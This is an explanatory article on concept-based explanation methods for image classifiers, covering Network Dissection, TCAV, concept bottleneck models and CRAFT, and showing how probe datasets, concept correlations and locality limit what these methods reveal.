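# How model design and concept vocabularies limit what explanation methods can reveal

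## What is a concept-based explanation, and where do choices enter?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that people can name and recognise, such as "bed", "striped" or "yellow belly". Researchers developed the idea mostly for image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. These networks work with pixel values and long lists of intermediate numbers, almost none of which have names. Explaining why a picture got the label "bedroom" therefore requires translating those numbers into concepts, and there are several incompatible ways to do this.

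The word "concept" has no agreed definition. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports one definition that admits only high-level features that matter to the model's decision, and another that admits any notion natural language can describe. Under the narrower definition, a feature is a concept only if the model uses it, but whether the model uses it is usually what we want to find out. Here, a concept is therefore a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, whether or not any network uses it. An explanation's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use.

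### One image through a scene classifier

Our example uses a photograph of a bedroom and a classifier from the experiments in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The classifier is a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained on Places365, a collection of about 1.6 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene.

The photograph passes through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit detects one visual pattern across the image. Its output is a coarse grid of numbers, high where the pattern is present and low elsewhere. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 has 512 units. The network then averages each grid into one number, leaving 512 numbers for the whole photograph. Everything up to this point is the backbone, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

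The classification head comes next. In this network it is a single layer with one weight for every pairing of a unit and a class. Write $a_k$ for the averaged activation of unit $k$ and $w_{y,k}$ for the weight that connects it to class $y$. The score of the class, called its logit, is (leaving out a constant)

$$\ell_y = \sum_k w_{y,k}\, a_k .$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only three classes, with made-up logits of 9 for "bedroom", 7 for "hotel room" and 4 for "living room", the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and under 1%, and the classifier would output "bedroom".

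Anyone can print all 186,880 weights of the head (512 units times 365 classes), and the printout would show exactly how activations become logits. But it would be useless to a person, because nobody knows what individual units, such as unit 212, stand for.

### Where the evidence lies: attribution maps

The quickest way to make the arithmetic visible is to put it back onto the picture. An attribution map scores each region or pixel by its contribution to the output. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that for a network with this kind of averaging step the map follows directly from the logit formula. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $p$, before averaging, then the contribution of that position to class $y$ is

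$$M_y(p) = \sum_k w_{y,k}\, a_k(p),$$

and the average of $M_y(p)$ over all positions gives back the logit. Each class gets its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. Many other attribution methods exist, most of them based on gradients or on covering up parts of the image, and they do not generally have this exact bookkeeping.

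If the map for the bedroom photograph is brightest over the bed, we still don't know whether the backbone responded to the shape of the bed, the pillows, or patterned fabric of any kind. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". A heatmap shows which region was important but doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method, described later, identified two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow, which suggests a possible reason for the label.

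### Naming single units: Network Dissection

An obvious way to find the "what" is to identify the pattern each unit responds to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this in *Network Dissection*. They needed a probe dataset, a set of images with concept labels used to link a trained model's behaviour to those concepts, so they built one called Broden from five existing collections. It covers some 1,200 concepts (colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes), and most of its labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

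The procedure runs every Broden image through the network and records the grid of activations of each unit. For unit $k$ it sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole dataset. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that human annotators marked as concept $c$, the match between unit and concept is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both added up over the dataset:

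$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, and the concept with the highest ratio becomes its label. This threshold is low, though Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not affect how the networks ranked. Ramaswamy and colleagues probed the bedroom classifier with images from the ADE20k part of Broden and got the label "chair" for unit 185, with a ratio of 0.077. The overlap between the regions where the unit activated most strongly and the annotated chairs was therefore less than 8% of their combined area.

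Bau and colleagues tested such labels by showing people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an older network, AlexNet, and asking whether a given phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

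An explanation of "bedroom" in this style would list the units with large weights for that class, together with their labels. However, each label describes only what its unit responds to, and a unit can detect chairs very well without influencing the bedroom logit.

### Directions instead of units: concept activation vectors and TCAV

A network also may not represent "bed" in a single unit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for concepts in combinations of units and related the result to the class score. For each image, the activations of a layer with $m$ units are a point in $m$-dimensional space. To test "bed", a user collects photographs with beds and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The concept activation vector $v_c$ is perpendicular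 to the classifier's boundary and points to the side with the bed photographs.

The next step measures whether moving in that direction raises the score of the class. For an image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ in the chosen layer, the sensitivity of class $y$ to concept $c$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{c,y}(x) = \nabla \ell_y\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v_c ,$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, computes this for every image of the class and reports the fraction for which it is positive. If nudging the activations towards "bed" raises the bedroom logit for 90 out of 100 bedroom photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

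The score counts only the sign of the effect, so a score of 0.9 means the effect is consistent but doesn't indicate its size. The result also depends on the choice of layer. The method would reveal almost nothing if applied to the 512 averaged activations of the bedroom classifier, because the head is linear. The gradient is therefore the same weight vector for every photograph, and the score can only be 0 or 1. The method can reveal more in earlier layers, where the gradient differs from image to image.

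Any set of images will yield a vector, even a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues guard against this by refitting the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and discarding the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out noise but doesn't establish that the vector represents what the user meant by the word, because the vector's meaning depends on the pictures. When they fitted a vector to images of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO images.

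### A weighted sum of concepts

Both of those methods look inside the network. A third family ignores the inside and fits a simple formula to the outputs. In *ELUDE* (2022), by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, each image $x$ has a list of human labels $z(x)$, with a 1 for every concept present and a 0 for every concept absent. The method searches for weights $W$ that predict the class $\hat y$ which the network assigned to each image:

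$$\min_W \; \sum_i \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat y_i,\, W^\top z(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1 .$$

The left term penalises disagreement with the network. The right term pushes weights to zero, leaving fewer concepts for a person to read.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* applies a formula of this kind to a bedroom classifier and keeps 37 concepts for "bedroom". The largest weight is +4.2, for bed. Windowpane has +0.8, sofa −1.3 and coffee table −1.5. A photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a curtain, a wall, a ceiling and a carpet scores 4.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 4.8, and adding a coffee table and a sofa would lower the score to 2.0. The formula is easy to follow and mostly sensible, but it also gives sky a weight of +1.3, and few people would list sky as a feature of a bedroom. Perhaps the annotated bedrooms tended to have a view, but the coefficient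 alone can't show whether that is the reason.

Such formulas can match a network very well when the task is simple. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues used six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) to reproduce 95.7% of the outputs of a version of the classifier that only separated indoor from outdoor scenes. The match got worse as the number of classes grew. Even a close match only shows a correlation between human labels and the network's outputs. The formula takes the annotators' label "bed" as input, not anything inside the network, so it could agree with a network that has no internal trace of beds and relies on something that usually accompanies them.

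### Building the concepts in: concept bottleneck models

One response is to stop explaining existing networks and build one that has to go through the concepts. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers tried it for recognising faces and animals, and neural networks without any such restriction soon overtook it in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone:

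$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c).$$

To make one out of an ordinary network, they resized one layer to have exactly as many units as there are concepts and added a penalty for each concept the layer got wrong. They compared several ways of training it. One can train $h$ on the true concept labels, independently of $g$. One can train $g$ and then fit $h$ to its predictions. Or one can train both together on a weighted sum,

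$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_c L_C\big(g_c(x_i), z_c(x_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the class, $L_C$ the error on a concept, and $\lambda$ how much the concepts matter relative to the class.

On CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, joint training gave a species error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The average concept error was 3.1%. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, the bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network. The main attraction is that a user can intervene on individual concepts, for example by setting the "bed" unit in a bedroom classifier of this type to zero and seeing whether the output changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a model with the same two parts. Concept detectors each return a probability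 (that a skin lesion has streaks, say), and a front-end model turns those probabilities into a diagnosis.

All this requires concept labels for the training images, which are expensive to collect. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids most of that expense. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method: freeze an existing backbone, fit a small layer (the concept projection) that maps its activations to concept scores, and train a new classification head on those scores. The concept labels come either from a separate probe dataset or from a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text that can score how well a phrase fits a picture. The name "post-hoc" is slightly misleading because it suggests an explanation of the original classifier, when the method actually replaces the original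 head and produces a new classifier with the same backbone.

### Discovering concepts without labels

Every method so far except the attribution map needs somebody to supply the concepts. Unsupervised concept discovery reverses the order, extracting recurring patterns from the activations and leaving people to name them afterwards. In Fel and colleagues' method, CRAFT, one gathers the images that the network assigns to "bedroom", cuts them into crops, and stacks the activations of all crops into a table $A$ with one row per crop. The method then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries,

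$$A \approx U W^\top .$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space that serves as a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept is in each crop. A person names a column, for instance "headboard", after looking at the crops with the highest values. Other methods cluster image segments or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. These methods don't fix the vocabulary in advance, but the names are still a human guess about what a set of crops has in common.

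### Faithfulness and concept alignment

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplied the usual terms for discussing which of the many explanations of one "bedroom" are true. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

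To turn this into a number one needs a surrogate: a simpler function that computes the model's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define a measure of faithfulness by a choice of surrogate $s$ and a distance $d$ between outputs. For a model $\phi$ and an explanation $E(x)$,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int d\big(\phi(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\, dx ,$$

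so that zero is a perfect result. For the weighted sum of 37 concepts, the surrogate is just the addition. The definition is clean, but it compares outputs, and two different computations can produce the same output. Jacovi and Goldberg list the premise that equal predictions imply equal reasoning among the assumptions that evaluations of faithfulness silently rely on. The problem has not gone away: *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, whose verdicts vary across tasks and models.

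Concept alignment, a separate property, is how well a unit, direction or score labelled with a concept responds to that concept and nothing else. Suppose a concept activation vector picks out beds almost perfectly, but the classification head gives that direction no weight. The vector is well aligned with "bed", but it is false that the network answered "bedroom" because of the bed. Alternatively, suppose a bottleneck model has a unit labelled "bed" that responds to pillows, and the head gives it a weight of 4.2. The weight is exactly what the head uses in its computation, but the unit's label is wrong. Improving one property therefore need not improve the other, and a test of one is not evidence about the other.

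The literature uses "faithfulness" both for concept alignment and for faithfulness to the model. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it minimises the expected error between predicted and true concepts on the task's images, which is concept alignment, and they note that their definition departs from others. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "faithfulness" and "concept alignment" almost interchangeably. They built a bottleneck for the bird photographs on concept scores from CLIP, a vision-language model, and it classified species with 75.84% accuracy but had a concept accuracy of only 24.43%. They describe the scores as unfaithful to the image, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) groups inaccurate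 concept detection with leakage, in which a concept prediction carries information beyond the named concept to the classification head.

This confusion affects whether people check their explanations. Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check faithfulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until it is verified. In a bottleneck model, Kumar and Ahuja are right about the arithmetic of the head, but everything the unit names imply still needs the verification that Jacovi and Goldberg call for. From here on, "faithfulness" means only the match between an explanation and the model's computation, and "concept alignment" means the match between a unit and its name.

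### Choices made before any method runs

Even a method that worked flawlessly would inherit decisions that somebody took earlier, often for reasons of convenience.

The most visible choice is the vocabulary. To assemble Broden, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 words as too general (for example, "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images. For *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues used only objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of their training images, which left 112 concepts. These choices are reasonable, but they rule out certain explanations, because a unit that responds to something outside the list will get a poor score or a wrong name.

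The probe dataset determines what the remaining words mean. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely because they have concept labels, and a different choice can change the explanation of the same model. Labeling also involves choices. For the birds, Koh and colleagues replaced noisy annotations with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings, even if its wings weren't visible in the image. Discovery methods don't need concept labels, but researchers still have to choose the images. Fel and colleagues recommend using every image the network assigns to a class, because using only the correctly classified ones would hide the network's mistakes.

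Some choices are made earlier, when the model is designed and trained. The training data affects which concepts the model forms. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained on scenes had more units that matched distinct concepts than networks trained on single objects, possibly because recognising a scene involves recognising many things in it. The architecture determines which explanation methods apply. Zhou and colleagues had to remove several layers from existing networks to make their maps work, which lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases, and CRAFT assumes that activations are never negative.

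The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, is another choice. Bau and colleagues examined a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs and found almost no colour detectors in it, since its inputs had no colour to detect. In a jointly trained bottleneck model, the objective includes a parameter, $\lambda$, that sets how much the concepts influence training. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, that influence disappears and the result is an ordinary network. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 because it gave the best species accuracy among the values they tried that kept concept accuracy high.

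## How much does an explanation depend on the images behind it?

Every explanation in terms of named concepts depends on both the images the model was trained on and a probe dataset, a second set of images that someone later chose to connect the model to words. The probe dataset is easier to study because researchers can swap it without changing the model, so any change in the explanation must come from the probe images.

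### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues made this swap with the bedroom classifier. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both collections are part of Broden, and both have labels for objects and parts. The weighted sums of concepts came out very different:

| Scene class | Largest weights with ADE20k | Largest weights with Pascal |
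|---|---|---|
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

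With ADE20k, the network seems to recognise a hockey arena by its ice and its goal. A reader who saw only the Pascal column might instead suspect that it confuses hockey with toys.

Part of the difference comes from how often each concept appears. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 photographs against 100. Weights are penalized, so a weight for "dog" stays in the formula only if it improves the match with the network by more than the penalty it adds. A hundred dog photographs spread over hundreds of scene types will rarely improve the match that much. "Dog" is therefore much more likely to enter the corn-field formula with Pascal, regardless of what the network does with dogs.

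But base rates can't fully explain the difference. Chairs appear in similar shares of ADE20k (16.7%) and Pascal (13.5%), yet "chair" is important for the legislative chamber only with ADE20k. The photographs also differ in what they show. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal sleeping on a bed, with little of the room in view, so a lamp may be out of frame and unable to count towards "bedroom". ADE20k has pictures of whole bedrooms.

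The labels of single units changed too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used Pascal, unit 185 went from "chair" (with a ratio of 0.077) to "horse" (0.153), and unit 257 went from "tent" (0.042) to "bus" (0.279). Of the 123 units that passed the threshold with both datasets, 60 received very different labels according to the paper's main text, and 69 according to its appendix. The others kept the same label or a close relative, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

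Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled out polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, as the main cause of the differing labels. Such units are common, and unit 185 may be one that responds to both chairs and horses, but only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels.

That check is weaker than it looks because the ratio depends on how common the concept is in the dataset. Each unit's activation threshold is set so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. If horses cover 0.02% of the total image area, even a unit that fired on every patch of horse would reach a ratio of at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. A low score for "horse" on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the unit ignores horses.

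In the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted concept activation vectors for 32 reasonably common concepts, one per concept and dataset, in the layer of 512 averaged activations. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, the vectors ranked the two correctly 92.0% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table. For "rock" it was −0.024. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the average is only slightly better than chance.

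Two perpendicular directions can both detect rocks because a linear classifier uses any feature that helps separate the images it is given. If rocks mostly appear on coasts in one dataset and next to sheep in the other, features for water will help in the first and features for wool in the second. The vectors may also differ because many weightings of the 512 numbers separate the same images about equally well, so even refitting on another sample from the same dataset would turn the vector somewhat. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference this accounts for, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

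Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues indicates how far the probe images are from the training images. They reset the network's classification head and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original outputs. The new head agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. The activations contain enough information for perfect agreement, since the original head has the same form and uses the same activations, but the probe images don't determine the right weights. In a similar test on the bird photographs, where the probe and training images come from the same collection, agreement was 89.3%.

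They advise choosing a probe dataset similar to the training data and applying the explanation only to images like those in the probe dataset. This is sensible but hard to do, since few large datasets have concept labels. They tested these methods on only one scene classifier, so the numbers could be quite different for another network. Schmalwasser and colleagues have since derived a bound on the error that a mismatched dataset can introduce into a concept layer.

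### What else a concept vector picks up

A suitable collection of images doesn't settle what a vector means. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces a synthetic dataset called Elements to study this problem. Each image contains four simple objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". A small convolutional network learned the classes almost perfectly. Since each class depends only on the named properties, we know which concepts should matter.

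They began with the choice of layer. Suppose a user fits a vector $u$ for "striped" in one layer and a vector $v$ for "striped" in a later one, and let $f$ be the part of the network in between. If both vectors stand for the same thing, adding $u$ early should have the same effect as adding $v$ late:

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for every activation vector } a.$$

The difference $f(a+u) - f(a)$ must therefore be the same for every image. This holds if $f$ is linear. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the only other possibility is a linear function plus one that repeats with period $u$, which would be strange for a trained network to compute.

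The ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, can respond differently to the same change in its input. Adding 2 to an activation of 5 raises the output by 2, adding 2 to −1 raises it by 1, and adding 2 to −5 leaves it at zero, so no single $v$ can match all three.

TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the concept vectors detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network but had no clear effect in earlier layers.

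To see how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. The layers rarely split evenly (5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively), but 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest, and testing a single layer would not reveal this.

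Another problem is entanglement, where a vector for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept.

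Even the small association distorted an explanation. In the second version, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", which is defined without reference to colour. Nicolson and colleagues think the network didn't use red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

This is decent evidence, but it only shows that the network doesn't *need* red. Only triangles were red in that dataset, so a red striped object had to be a striped triangle, and the network could have learned to use red as an extra cue. A picture of a red striped square would help settle this, but that version of the dataset contains none.

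Mutually exclusive concepts are entangled as well. The vector for "red" tended to point away from "blue" and "green", so a step along it makes an image more red, less blue and less green. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses entanglement in celebrity face photographs, where some attributes tend to occur together in images of men. Its method adds a penalty that pushes the concept vectors towards right angles with each other while keeping each one pointed at its own concept. The adjusted vectors worked better for inserting a single concept into an image.

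Concept vectors shouldn't always be at right angles, though, because some concepts, such as blue and sky, are related. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* criticises current concept-based models for failing to capture such relationships.

Concept vectors can also depend on position. When Nicolson and colleagues used probe images with stripes only on the left, they got a vector for "stripes on the left". Such vectors can be used to test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score of the vector for stripes on the right was often no different from that of a random vector. But a vector can also become tied to a position by accident, if the object sits in the same place in every probe image.

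The most practical warning is about the negative examples, the images without the concept, which get much less attention than the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular vascular structures. With random images as negatives, the linear classifiers behind these vectors were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

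However, the improved vector for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Both vectors had the same negatives, lesions without vascular structures, so both had probably become detectors for vascular structures of any kind. The pattern disappeared with random negatives.

A user could easily have missed this, because many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors for the medical features could produce meaningful scores.

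### Concepts that always occur together

Better probe images can repair some of these problems. They can't help if the difficulty lies in the images from which the model learned.

Suppose every yellow-bellied bird in a training set also has a black crown, and no other bird has one. A classifier adds up concepts to get the score for some species. Let $b$ be 1 if the bird has a yellow belly and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ do the same for the black crown:

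$$s = w_b\, b + w_c\, c + \text{other concepts}.$$

For each training bird, $b$ and $c$ are either both 1 or both 0. If the two concepts together should add 2 to the score, any pair of weights with $w_b + w_c = 2$ fits the data equally well. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable. The differences appear only on birds that break the pattern:

| $w_b$ | $w_c$ | Both concepts | Yellow belly only | Black crown only |
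|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

More photographs of the same kind won't help. One reliable example of a yellow-bellied bird without a black crown would be enough, because its score gives $w_b$, and subtracting that from 2 gives $w_c$. A black-crowned bird without a yellow belly would work just as well.

Training will still produce some pair of weights. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values, like the one in the concept formulas above, rules out the last row but doesn't favor any of the other three, since their absolute values all add up to 2. A penalty on the squares gives 1 and 1. These weights are equal because of the penalty, so their equality isn't evidence about birds.

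Real correlations are rarely perfect, but when two inputs are strongly correlated, only the few examples where they differ can separate their effects. In ordinary linear regression with two correlated inputs, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Compared with uncorrelated inputs, the variance is about 5 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as large at 0.99.

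The consequences depend on where the ambiguity lies. Suppose somebody fits such a formula to an existing network, and it gives all the weight to the yellow belly. If the network can tell bellies from crowns and relies on crowns, the explanation is wrong, and showing the network a few unusual birds will expose the error. Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma vectors may be an example, since a network could separate regular from irregular structures along a different direction from the ones they fitted.

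Alternatively, the network may never have learned to tell the two apart. It might have a single feature that responds to either, or it might detect crowns and use them to predict bellies. In both cases, there is no correct way to divide credit between the two concepts, because the network doesn't detect them separately. Separating them requires changing the training, since no choice of probe images can create a distinction that the network doesn't make.

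### When the model doesn't learn the difference

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) produced the second situation on purpose. They generated images with two to four solid shapes and trained the first part of a concept bottleneck model to predict which shapes are present. In the training images, they varied the correlation between two of the shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They tested the model on images where the two appeared independently.

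When trained on all 10,000 images, the model performed well until the correlation reached about 0.9. Above that, its accuracy on the icosphere fell, while its accuracy on the torus was unaffected. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere, roughly as expected if the "icosphere" unit was only detecting the torus. With less training data, performance began to drop at lower correlations.

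Which concept the model learns badly depends on the pair. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, the model learned both badly (66.1% and 78.4%). Correlations also affected shapes outside the pair. When cubes always came with tori, accuracy on cylinders dropped to 77.2%, although cylinders weren't correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders normally share features, which the network doesn't develop if it can predict cubes from tori. Training a separate network for each concept mostly removed this effect, which supports their explanation.

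The usual evaluation does not reveal any of this. A model trained with a correlation of 0.89 on half the data had good accuracy for both shapes on test images with the same correlation. Looking separately at the images that contained only one of the two shapes revealed the problem, as did removing a shape from an image and checking whether the prediction changed.

Heidemann and colleagues applied the same checks to real photographs. In the bird dataset, the strongest correlations are between neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. The model was less accurate on images with only one concept of a strongly correlated pair than on images with both or neither. When they erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still confidently predicted two of the three after they erased the whole head.

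### Which part of the picture a concept prediction uses

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) examines where in the image a concept prediction gets its information. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept, such as the tail for "tail colour". A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect the concept prediction.

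Their first experiments used images with up to eight positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so the left side gave no clue about the right. They trained networks with three to seven layers, all of which reached perfect accuracy, and then searched for the change outside a concept's region that would alter its prediction most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction moved by at least 0.4 on average in every network, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer ones. (They call this measure "locality leakage", but it is different from leakage as defined earlier.)

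Network depth seemed to matter more than parameter count, although this pattern didn't hold for networks without convolutions. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial examples all failed to bring the figure below 0.6 without hurting accuracy.

These results are striking because there was no correlation to exploit. However, the search can produce images unlike any the network has received, and networks are known to behave oddly on such images. In a milder test, Raman and colleagues covered individual shapes in their synthetic images. Covering the relevant shape moved the seven-layer model's prediction by 0.50, while covering an irrelevant one moved it by 0.05. So on this dataset the network mostly relied on the relevant shape, although someone trying to fool it could do so by changing other parts of the image.

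On the bird photographs, the model's predictions depended little more on the body part that a concept refers to than on unrelated parts. Covering the relevant part changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was hidden. The gap was wider (0.144 against 0.095) for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. A black patch is unnatural in a photograph, but using the average colour instead made no real difference for the birds.

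Raman and colleagues think the model infers the colour of the tail from the head or body, perhaps because some training photographs don't show the tail. The labels probably encourage this, because Koh and colleagues assigned colours by majority vote, even to parts that weren't visible. A model trained on those labels has to predict a tail colour even when the tail is hidden, and it can only succeed by recognising what kind of bird it is. The "white tail" unit might then be closer to a detector for species that usually have white tails.

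A theorem in the same paper shows how good such indirect predictions can be. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and there are $s$ cues among them (a black head, say) that each imply a particular value of the target concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Suppose also that each cue is present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. Then some function of the known concepts predicts the target with an error of at most

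$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

The first term covers misleading cues. The second is the chance that no cue is present, if the cues occur independently. With ten cues, each present in 30% of images and 98% reliable, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. A predictor of tail colour could therefore be right about 95% of the time without using any pixels from the tail. The theorem shows that high accuracy can't rule out such a predictor, not that training will find one.

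Newer kinds of bottleneck model don't clearly solve the problem. Raman and colleagues tested one that represents each concept as a probability distribution. Its predictions changed by 0.008 when they covered the relevant part of a bird and by 0.007 when they covered an irrelevant part. The model is less sensitive to irrelevant parts, but it also hardly reacts to the relevant one. It did better on COCO, where the changes were 0.024 for relevant parts and 0.008 for irrelevant ones.

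### Finding images that break the pattern

Training on more varied images seems to make concept predictions more consistent. Raman and colleagues trained models on only a fraction of the concept combinations in each dataset, then compared their predictions on pairs of real images that agreed on one concept but differed in others. The more combinations a model had seen, the less its prediction for the shared concept varied. Leaving out combinations also meant leaving out images, so part of the benefit may come from having more data.

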